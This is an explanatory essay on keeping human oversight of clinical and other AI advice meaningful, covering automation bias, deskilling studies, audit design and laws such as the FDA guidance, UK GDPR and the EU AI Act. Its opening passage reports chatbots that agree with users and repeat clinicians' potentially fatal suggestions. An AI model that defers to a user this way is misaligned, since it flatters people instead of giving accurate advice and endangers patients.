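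The models also repeated dangerous advice. Lopez and colleagues suggested next steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal, and ran each case 20 times. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these suggestions at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. In three models, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to bad suggestions, but did not reliably stop it from repeating the most dangerous ones. None of these models is the latest from its developer, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

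For models that tend to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians to get the AI's analysis before entering their own. Clinicians can do this without reading the analysis first, because the software can run the AI on the case alone and hide the result until the clinician has recorded an answer. That way, neither opinion influences the other.

### Letting the AI decide which cases need two people

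A second human opinion on every case is expensive, and an AI can help choose the cases that need one. A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared ordinary double reading of mammograms with a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, who could see the AI's output, and those with the highest scores went to two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results. Radiologists with the AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 ecancer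 report.

This is stronger evidence than the experiments with written cases or small sets of images, because it comes from real screening and includes cancers that appeared later. It shows that replacing many human second opinions with AI can be good for patients, but not that the remaining radiologist can catch the AI's errors. If the software gives a low score to a mammogram that shows a cancer, the woman loses her second reader when she most needs one. The better overall results mean that the AI's help more than made up for these errors, so a programme could reasonably accept them. It would still need planted errors or blind rereading to find out how many such cases there are.

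### A procedure for recording both opinions

If a hospital wants an independent human judgement on each case, it can combine the forensic approach with the lesson about chatbots:

1. Give the AI the case without the overseer's notes or provisional answer, and store its output out of sight.
2. Have the overseer record a conclusion and how confident they are, then lock that entry.
3. Reveal the AI's advice.
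4. Let the overseer keep or change their answer, but require a short reason for any change. "I deferred to the AI" should be acceptable, or people will invent something that sounds better.
5. Send disagreements to a third judge, who examines the case before seeing either answer.

Asking people for reasons only when they change their minds makes it easier to ignore good advice. The veterinary radiologists rarely changed their answers even without having to give reasons. If the AI is very accurate, the hospital should also ask overseers for a reason when they reject advice the AI is confident in.

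The fifth step should apply to all disagreements between the first answers, not just those that remain after the overseer has seen the advice. Suppose the radiologist, the AI and the third judge are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, with unrelated errors. In 1,000 cases, the radiologist and the AI agree on the right answer in 810, agree on the wrong one in 10, and disagree in 180. If the third judge settles all 180 disagreements, 162 come out right, for a total of 972. Now suppose the radiologist sees the advice and adopts it in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. Only 90 cases reach the third judge, and the total falls to 936.

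Real third judges will do less well, because disputed cases tend to be hard. They will never see the ten cases in which the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake unless the hospital adds a random sample of cases on which the two agreed. The sample also stops the judges from assuming that every case is in dispute. The FBI's non-matches have a similar effect on its verifiers.

A hospital that is especially worried about missing disease may not want a third judge. It could instead order further tests whenever either the radiologist or the AI flags something suspicious. *Discrepant screening mammography assessments* (2015), a Dutch study of disagreements between readers, found that arbitration after blind reading would reduce recalls but also the share of cancers found.

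In the example above, if recording a first answer takes one minute and a third reading takes ten, the procedure adds about 47 hours of work per 1,000 cases, 30 of them for third readings. If the radiologist and the AI were each right 97% of the time, they would disagree on about 58 cases, and the third readings would take just under 10 hours. The hospital also gives up any time it hoped to save by letting radiologists go straight to the region the AI has marked.

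For some work, this cost isn't worth paying:

- In an emergency, a radiologist should see a flag for a large clot immediately.
- When checking is quick and reliable, as with two invoices that the software has paired as duplicates, an unaided search adds little.
- If overseers can't judge the cases unaided, their first answers will be guesses, and writing them down may make people reluctant to accept better advice.
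- When the AI is so accurate that most overrides are mistakes, making people more attached to their own answers will probably lower accuracy.
- For repetitive, low-risk decisions, staff may start typing anything that unlocks the advice, which makes the first answer as empty as a nurse's routine second signature.

Outside emergencies, the hospital can still use the procedure on a random 5% of such cases. It would then have some unaided judgements to compare with the AI's advice and the final decisions, at about a twentieth of the cost.

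## Keeping the ability to judge unaided

Asking radiologists to record their own conclusion before seeing the AI's is useful only as long as they can read scans well unaided. Relying on AI can erode that skill, so a department that meets the ability version of the standard today can fail it later with the same staff and rules.

Radiologists who learned to read scans before AI software arrived can lose the skill through lack of practice, and those who trained with the software may never have acquired it. The first group probably needs a refresher, while the second needs training it never received. A hospital can detect lost skill by comparing radiologists' unaided results with their own earlier unaided results. Radiologists who never had the skill have no such earlier results, so the hospital has to compare them with others who trained without AI.

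### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box on the video around anything that looks like a polyp. A common measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, cite an estimate that each extra percentage point in this rate goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer.

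Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5).

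Chance is an unlikely explanation, but something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

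The colonoscopies done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced, although that difference could be chance. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, we might expect the software to make up for it. Perhaps it made up for only part of the loss, or perhaps the patients and the workload had changed for everyone.

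Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In that case, the doctors could still find the polyps if they looked as hard as before. That would be easier to fix than lost skill, but doctors would miss more of their patients' polyps either way.

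*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

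| | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors: at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors: at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors: same measure | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either Norwegian group. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The odds here are the number of colonoscopies with a polyp divided by the number without, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change. The lower end of the interval translates into a detection rate like this:

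$$\frac{0.283}{0.717} \times 0.76 \approx 0.30 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.30}{1 + 0.30} \approx 23\%$$

The Norwegian data are therefore equally compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and with a rise to about 31%. The difference between the two countries' odds ratios could be due to chance, and the Norwegian ratio for experienced doctors is not adjusted for changes in patient mix.

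If the difference is real, the studies' designs may explain it. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, which resembles a sudden outage. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and most did dozens or hundreds of colonoscopies in the last phase, so a dip in the first few would hardly affect the average. Pedersen and colleagues think that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

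The Norwegian study also used a different measure. It counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, with the doctors judging size by eye. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss tiny polyps, the Polish measure could show it but the Norwegian one would not. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a large change. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have taken little notice of the software, which would have given them little chance to become dependent on it.

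The less experienced doctors' rise from 31.9% to 36.3% is misleading. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had low detection rates, so the total mostly reflected their colleagues' better results. Once the analysis accounted for who did each colonoscopy, the odds ratio was 1.03. These doctors had also gained well over a year's experience by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

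A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning that covers the literature up to August 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Hospitals should take seriously the possibility that their doctors will do worse on the first day of an outage, but nobody has shown that AI causes a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors.

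### Which skills pilots keep

Airlines have had this problem for longer than hospitals. On a modern airliner, an autopilot can move the controls while a flight management computer works out the route and follows it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various systems.

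The 16 pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Yet without those aids, the pilots strayed off course only once in 48 tests while approaching the airport area.

Navigation was much worse. Every pilot had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but seven then misjudged where to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors.

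The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made some instruments give false readings. The pilots almost always noticed a problem but often did not identify it. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots never checked the others, and all five left their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment does not prove that the pilots were once better. But it fits a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months and lost much more of their ability to remember procedures and track their position than of their ability to handle the controls. Judging an AI's advice is probably closer to diagnosing a faulty altimeter than to holding a course, which suggests that overseers need regular practice even if they learned the work thoroughly.

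Watching the automation closely might provide some of that practice. Pilots who reported that their minds wandered more made more navigation errors, though this is only a correlation. People also find it hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails. Pilots who said they sometimes did refresher training on puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

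The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that airline pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight. The FAA's non-binding *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand in normal service when conditions allow, including for some entire departures and arrivals. The captain decides when, based on factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue. It also recommends testing pilots with unexpected situations, because a pilot may do well on a standard exercise mainly through repetition.

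The FAA does not recommend a fixed amount of manual flying, and it tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. It gave the same advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). However, the US regulation in LegalFix's *§ 121.441* requires captains to take a proficiency check every 12 months and either a check or an approved simulator course every six months. A pilot who fails the check cannot fly for the airline until they pass.

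### People who learn with AI

Pilots like those in the simulator learned to navigate before they began using a computer to do it. People who start with AI may not learn the skill at all. Whether this happens is easier to study, because experimenters can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some students practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. They then took a test on the same material without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

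| Students practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| A version that gave only hints | 127% more | No different |

The students with the best practice results learned no more than those who had practised alone. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. When trainees write scan reports with AI, a hospital can't use those reports or the trainees' own opinions to judge whether they are learning to read scans.

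Adults who already work in a field can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and did not finish the task significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may already have been less interested in learning or less able.

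The design of the AI seems to affect how much people learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compares a purpose-built learning system with an ordinary AI assistant in a study based on the bar exam. Learners gained about half a standard deviation more from the purpose-built system, but it had no clear advantage over an AI that simply acted as a teacher. The groups were small, and the result covers only learning measured immediately afterwards.

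AI may even help beginners learn colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors and did not assign them at random. The AI draws a box around a polyp, which may teach a trainee what polyps look like, whereas a student given the finished answer to a maths problem can skip the work. A trainee who waits for the box instead of looking for polyps would lose that benefit.

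### A schedule for unaided work

A hospital that wants its radiologists to keep the skill could start with this schedule:

1. Decide which skills to keep, such as finding clots on scans that the software calls clear and reading the normal number of scans during an outage.
2. Withhold the AI's advice on a random 5% of each radiologist's scans until they have recorded a conclusion.
3. Every six months, give each radiologist a test without AI, using old scans with known answers. Allow only the normal time per scan, include unusual cases, and use new scans each time.
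4. Compare the results with a pass mark set in advance.
5. Retrain and retest anyone who fails.

With scans, the hospital can reveal the AI's finding before anyone acts on the report. In a colonoscopy, it is too late to look again once the doctor has removed the camera. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study by Sinonquel and colleagues that suggests a solution. The doctor worked without seeing the AI's output, while an observer watched the output and stayed in contact with the doctor. While the camera is still in place, the observer can point out anything the doctor has missed. Using an observer is too expensive for routine work but feasible for an occasional practice session.

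The pass mark should depend on what the hospital needs radiologists to do. If they need to cover an outage, a reasonable minimum is the standard patients got before the software arrived, not the department's current average. Comparing radiologists with that average would hide a decline they all shared, and in Poland most of the doctors' detection rates fell. A hospital should therefore test its radiologists before installing the software and keep the results.

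The test must score missed clots and false alarms separately and include enough scans for a reliable result. Suppose the hospital wants radiologists to find at least 80% of clots. The table shows how often a radiologist would pass if the pass mark were finding 80% of the clots in the test.

| Radiologist's true detection rate | Chance of passing with 20 clots | Chance of passing with 60 clots |
|---|---|---|
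| 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 75% | 41% | 23% |

On a test with 20 clots, about four in ten radiologists below the standard would pass. With 60 clots, nearly a quarter still would. The hospital can raise the pass mark to catch more of them, but more good radiologists will then fail. It can also combine the results of several tests, but a decline would then take longer to show.

A radiologist who fails the test should first retake it with different scans, since a good radiologist will occasionally fail by chance. If they fail again, the hospital can give them more time per scan to see whether the problem is speed or skill. Someone who does well with more time may just need practice searching without the alerts, perhaps in a week of reading with the AI switched off. Someone who still misses clots needs teaching, with feedback on each scan, and then a new test.

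Meanwhile they can keep working with the AI, but should not be the only person responsible for catching clots it misses. A colleague could also read the scans the software has marked clear. If half the department fails, the problem is the schedule or how the software fits into the work, and sending people on courses one at a time won't fix it.

New radiologists should pass the same test before they start relying on AI. The drawback is the delay, since beginners' patients may benefit most from it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority for the software, because in Norway it helped only the less experienced doctors.

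A hospital can give patients the benefit of AI while trainees still search the scans themselves. It can hide the AI's markings until the trainee has read the scan, as the Royal College of Radiologists' draft would allow, and then have the trainee explain any difference to a supervisor. As trainees approach the pass mark, they can see the AI's advice earlier on some scans, so that they also learn to work with it as they will later. Regular tests without AI would show whether they are still improving.

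The evidence for any particular schedule is thin. The 5% and the six months are both guesses, and the nearest precedent is the timetable for airline captains. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of work with the AI switched off, but do not say how long or how frequent these should be. Spadaccini and colleagues list such sessions among the ideas that researchers should investigate.

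Hospitals could find out how much practice without AI radiologists need by randomly assigning them to read none, 5% or 20% of their scans without it for a year, then giving them all the same test. One department would have too few radiologists for a clear answer, so several would need to pool their results. Until someone does this, a hospital should rely more on the test than on the amount of practice, because radiologists who keep passing are probably practicing enough.

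### Skills a hospital can let go

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Few accountants could still do a year's books by hand quickly. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A doctor whose software watches for polyps might work harder to expose every fold of the bowel. They call this shift skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing, working badly or misleading.

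Practice takes time that radiologists could spend on patients, so a hospital should not try to preserve every skill. But before it lets one go, it should list what the skill was doing and find another safeguard for each job:

| What unaided reading did | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| Caught clots that the software missed | A second detection program that makes different errors |
| Kept the service running in an outage | A backup system, or an agreement with a hospital that can take over the reading |
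| Supplied correct answers for testing the software | A small group of specialists who keep the skill, or later tests on the patients |
| Taught new radiologists | Teaching by those specialists |

Each replacement needs its own test. A hospital that relies on a second program should check how many of the first program's missed clots the second one finds, since two programs trained on similar scans may miss the same ones. A similar problem arose in one of the flight simulator failures, when the researchers blocked the sensors that supply every airspeed indicator in the cockpit. Nearly all the pilots checked the other instruments, as they should, but all the airspeed readings were wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

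A backup system can fail along with the main one if they share a data centre, a supplier or a network connection. A hospital whose backup would go down in the same outage still needs people who can read scans without AI.

The decision to stop practising may also be difficult to reverse. A department can at first retrain people who once had the skill, but when they retire, nobody will be left to teach it. Keeping a few specialists in practice takes little effort by comparison, and they can also test whether the other safeguards still work.

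## Writing the requirement into law and audits

A hospital can test its radiologists voluntarily, but many organisations will do only what their regulator requires. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems. Under US medical software law and European data protection law, an organisation instead faces lighter rules if a person genuinely reviews the advice, which gives it a reason to exaggerate how much its reviewers do.

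### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as lab results and treatment guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. The developer must also intend professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

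Software that looks for clots on CT scans fails the first criterion, even if a radiologist can easily check its results. The fourth criterion matters for programs that work from the patient's record, such as one that lists treatments for kidney failure.

The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains what developers should provide to meet the fourth criterion. They should identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, and point out anything missing or unexpected in a patient's data. In one example, a program ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It meets the criterion because doctors get the full study reports and can see which studies best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments fails because it provides neither the reports nor the information about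 which studies match best.

This is closest to the checking reading, because a doctor who could not have ranked the drugs alone can still use the studies to check the ranking. But the criterion applies to the software and its labelling, and the FDA suggests testing with users only in some cases. Nobody has to show that doctors read the studies or would notice a bad recommendation.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA dealt with urgent decisions under the third criterion. In its January 2026 guidance, it says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A program that estimates long-term heart risk can therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*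 (2026) notes that the overall approach is the same and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, the FDA also added that it will consider how automated the software is.

The FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This change probably reduces physicians' independence very little, because in the sepsis experiment described earlier, listing a plan as an option influenced them about as much as recommending it alone.

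The FDA can regulate software that fails the fourth criterion as a device and require evidence that it works, but failing the criterion does not ban the software. It is sensible for the FDA to evaluate the software when professionals cannot check the advice themselves, though this leaves open how well they check the advice that they can.

### A judge who would have decided the same

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. When Loomis challenged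 the use of the score, the judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* in 2016, partly because of that statement. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must carry warnings, including one that the developer keeps its method secret.

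The judge was in effect claiming to have met the same-answer reading, but the statement is weak evidence of that. People are bad at reconstructing what they would have thought without advice they have already seen. The judge also made the statement after Loomis had requested a new sentencing hearing, and admitting that the score had mattered would have strengthened that request.

The judge may still have been right about probation. The file recorded 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The sentence's length is harder to settle, because the two charges carried up to 17 and a half years, and the same facts could have justified many sentences in that range. A list of independent factors can show that a sentence is defensible, but not that the judge would have chosen it without the score.

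The judge said the score reinforced conclusions drawn from Loomis's history. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so the judge was partly counting the same facts twice. The score may have added something by comparing Loomis with other offenders, though the court noted that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin.

One justice wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. This distinction is difficult to apply, because considering a score is useful only if the score can sometimes change the sentence. A court that wanted better evidence of a score's influence could have judges write down a provisional sentence and their reasons before they open the risk report. The defendant could then see what changed after the judge read it.

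### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

UK data protection law used to prohibit computers from making most significant decisions about people on their own. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this ban from 5 February 2026, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations can now automate many of these decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

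Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria for the person involved:

1. They review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome.
2. They are able to influence the outcome.
3. They have the authority and discretion to change the decision.
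4. They have the training and qualifications to understand how the system works, what its outputs mean and where it may fail.
5. They take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks as a substitute, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a hospital automatically accepted the AI's high-confidence advice, those decisions would therefore probably count as solely automated. Spot checks can still help show whether reviewers are doing their job. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person was involved.

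The list is closest to the checking reading, combined with authority to act on the result. It does not require that the reviewer could have made the decision alone or has ever caught an error. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager reviews the data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, and the manager can easily check the relevant facts. A score from a complex profile would be much harder to review, and the ICO warns that reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge such scores.

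The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on online advertising, still describes the guidance as forthcoming. The criteria may therefore change, but the definition in the Act already applies.

### European data protection authorities

The EU's older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to such decisions.

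The Dutch data protection authority has come closer than the ICO to asking for counterfactual independence. The consultation version of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, which is the ability reading in almost the same words. The authority suggests having reviewers decide several cases before the algorithm does and regularly giving them cases to decide without it. It also recommends "mystery shopping", which tests the wrong-advice reading by introducing misleading outputs to see whether reviewers detect them.

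In a section on the order of data, the authority warns about anchoring. A reviewer who first sees the label "potential fraudster" may judge everything that follows in that light. The authority adds that sorting people alphabetically by town could make someone from Amsterdam more likely to face investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. The label is probably the bigger problem, since reviewers have to take it into account. The authority asks organisations to consider what effect the order might have, but does not require them to show the algorithm's output last.

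The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guidance as practical help for organisations. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the final version includes monitoring how often reviewers override the algorithm. That rate can only be a starting point for investigation, which is how the authority treated it in the consultation version.

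The EDPS, which oversees the EU's own institutions, went further in May 2026. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* asks institutions to test operators periodically without the system, to inject anomalies regularly where this is safe, and to measure how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also asks that more than one person independently oversee high-stakes decisions. These items cover both the ability reading and the wrong-advice reading.

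However, the EDPS designed the checklist for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance tool. The checklist also sets no pass marks, so an institution could tick the box for testing its operators even if they all failed.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

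Article 14 is closest to the checking reading. Its mention of detecting anomalies also points towards the wrong-advice reading, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Making overseers aware of bias may not help much. In the hiring and lending experiment described earlier, warning professionals that the AI might lead them to discriminate did not make them less likely to follow it.

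The Act is stricter when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. But "separately" does not clearly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion, and both may know that the computer has proposed a match. As the Mayfield case showed, several experts can agree on a wrong match that came from a computer search. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refused claim.

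None of these duties apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the later date in *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A hospital's clot-detection software would normally belong to this group.

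### Whether people can do what these laws ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies can make matters worse. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it, and that person may then take the blame for its mistakes.

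The experiments in earlier sections support a more limited version of the first objection. When the British mammogram readers could see the AI's output, they caught fewer of the cancers it had missed, but they still caught some. Experience, the display and the kind of error all affect how many errors people catch, so lawmakers cannot assume either that a trained reviewer will be effective or that oversight is always useless.

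Green proposed making agencies responsible for showing that oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review and approve the plan. Lawmakers could extend this by requiring regular tests once the system is in use, much as the EDPS checklist suggests.

In their paper on compliance, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the difficulty with mandatory tests. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing real overseers is expensive and the results depend on the setting. A small clinic could use a large hospital's test cases but not its results, because the clinic's staff and workload are different. Regulators would also have to decide which changes to the AI require a new test.

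The alternative is to wait for something to go wrong and then prove that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the AI Act makes this difficult because its awareness requirement is hard to enforce and applies mainly to providers, although the employer's working conditions can also cause the bias. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and the organisations using their systems be accountable.

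Even with better standards, one bad decision would seldom prove bias. A patient whose radiologist approved a wrong flag from the AI would have to show that the radiologist would have read the scan correctly without it. The patient would usually be no more able to find this out than the defendants in the bail trial were.

A duty to test avoids much of this problem, because the regulator only has to show that the organisation did not run the test or ignored the result. The duty doesn't help a person who wants to overturn a particular decision, so the law could also entitle them to a fresh decision if the organisation has no evidence that its oversight works.

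### A model clause

The following clause could go into a regulation, a hospital policy or a contract. The percentages and periods are examples.

1. The organisation shall list each kind of AI error that it relies on overseers to catch. For each kind, it shall set the minimum share they must catch and the maximum share of correct advice they may reject, in the time available in normal work.
2. Throughout the year, the organisation shall place wrong and correct advice among ordinary cases, without affecting any real decision, and measure both shares.
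3. Where overseers have to find something that the AI has not pointed out, the organisation shall test them without the AI every six months.
4. On a random 5% of cases, excluding emergencies, overseers shall record a conclusion before they can see the AI's advice.
5. Someone independent of the department and the AI's supplier shall choose the test cases and score the results.
6. If overseers miss a limit, the organisation shall retrain and retest them. Until they pass, it shall provide another safeguard against that kind of error or stop using the AI where the error could occur.
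7. The organisation shall repeat the tests after any change to the AI, its display or the workload that could affect the results.
8. If the organisation has no valid test results from the past 12 months, anyone whom a decision significantly affects may have it made again by a competent person who has not seen the AI's advice.

The second paragraph covers the wrong-advice reading and the third covers the ability reading. The fourth provides evidence of how much the AI influences decisions and whether the changes are improvements. It has no pass mark, and the clause deliberately does not require overseers to give the same answer with and without the AI, because many changed answers are corrections.

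The limits need precise wording, because "at least 70%" could mean either the share of planted errors that overseers catch in the test or a true catch rate that the regulator can be confident of. The second meaning requires a test score above 70%. The organisation should also base the limits on how much harm the errors would do, not on what its overseers currently achieve.

An organisation could follow the whole clause and still break data protection law. Under the ICO's draft, for example, a person would have to review every significant decision that the organisation does not want to treat as solely automated.

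### An audit record and how to game it

For each case, the software should record the following automatically:

- the version of the AI, its advice and when the advice first became visible to the overseer;
- the overseer's first conclusion, if the case was in the 5% sample, and when they locked it;
- the final decision and the reason for any change;
- whether the case was a test, and the correct answer if anyone has established it.

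A regulator can compare a random sample of these entries with the software's original logs. If 5% of the entries are false and the logs would expose them, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are false, the regulator needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

Accurate entries can still give a misleading picture, as the table shows.

| What the record shows | How someone could game it | What a regulator could check |
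|---|---|---|
| Overseers catch most planted errors | The organisation plants obvious errors or warns staff about the test | Whether the AI's real errors are harder to spot, and whether staff rejected more correct advice during the test |
| Overseers pass the tests without AI | Only the best staff take them, or the cases get reused | Results from staff chosen at random from the rota, using new cases |
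| Overseers record a conclusion before seeing the advice | They look at the advice on another screen | Whether their first conclusions follow wrong advice that the software was supposed to be hiding |
| Overseers often override the AI | They reject some advice at random | Separate rejection rates for wrong and correct advice |
| Overseers explain their changes | They paste a stock phrase or have a chatbot write the reason | Whether they can explain a few recent decisions in person |
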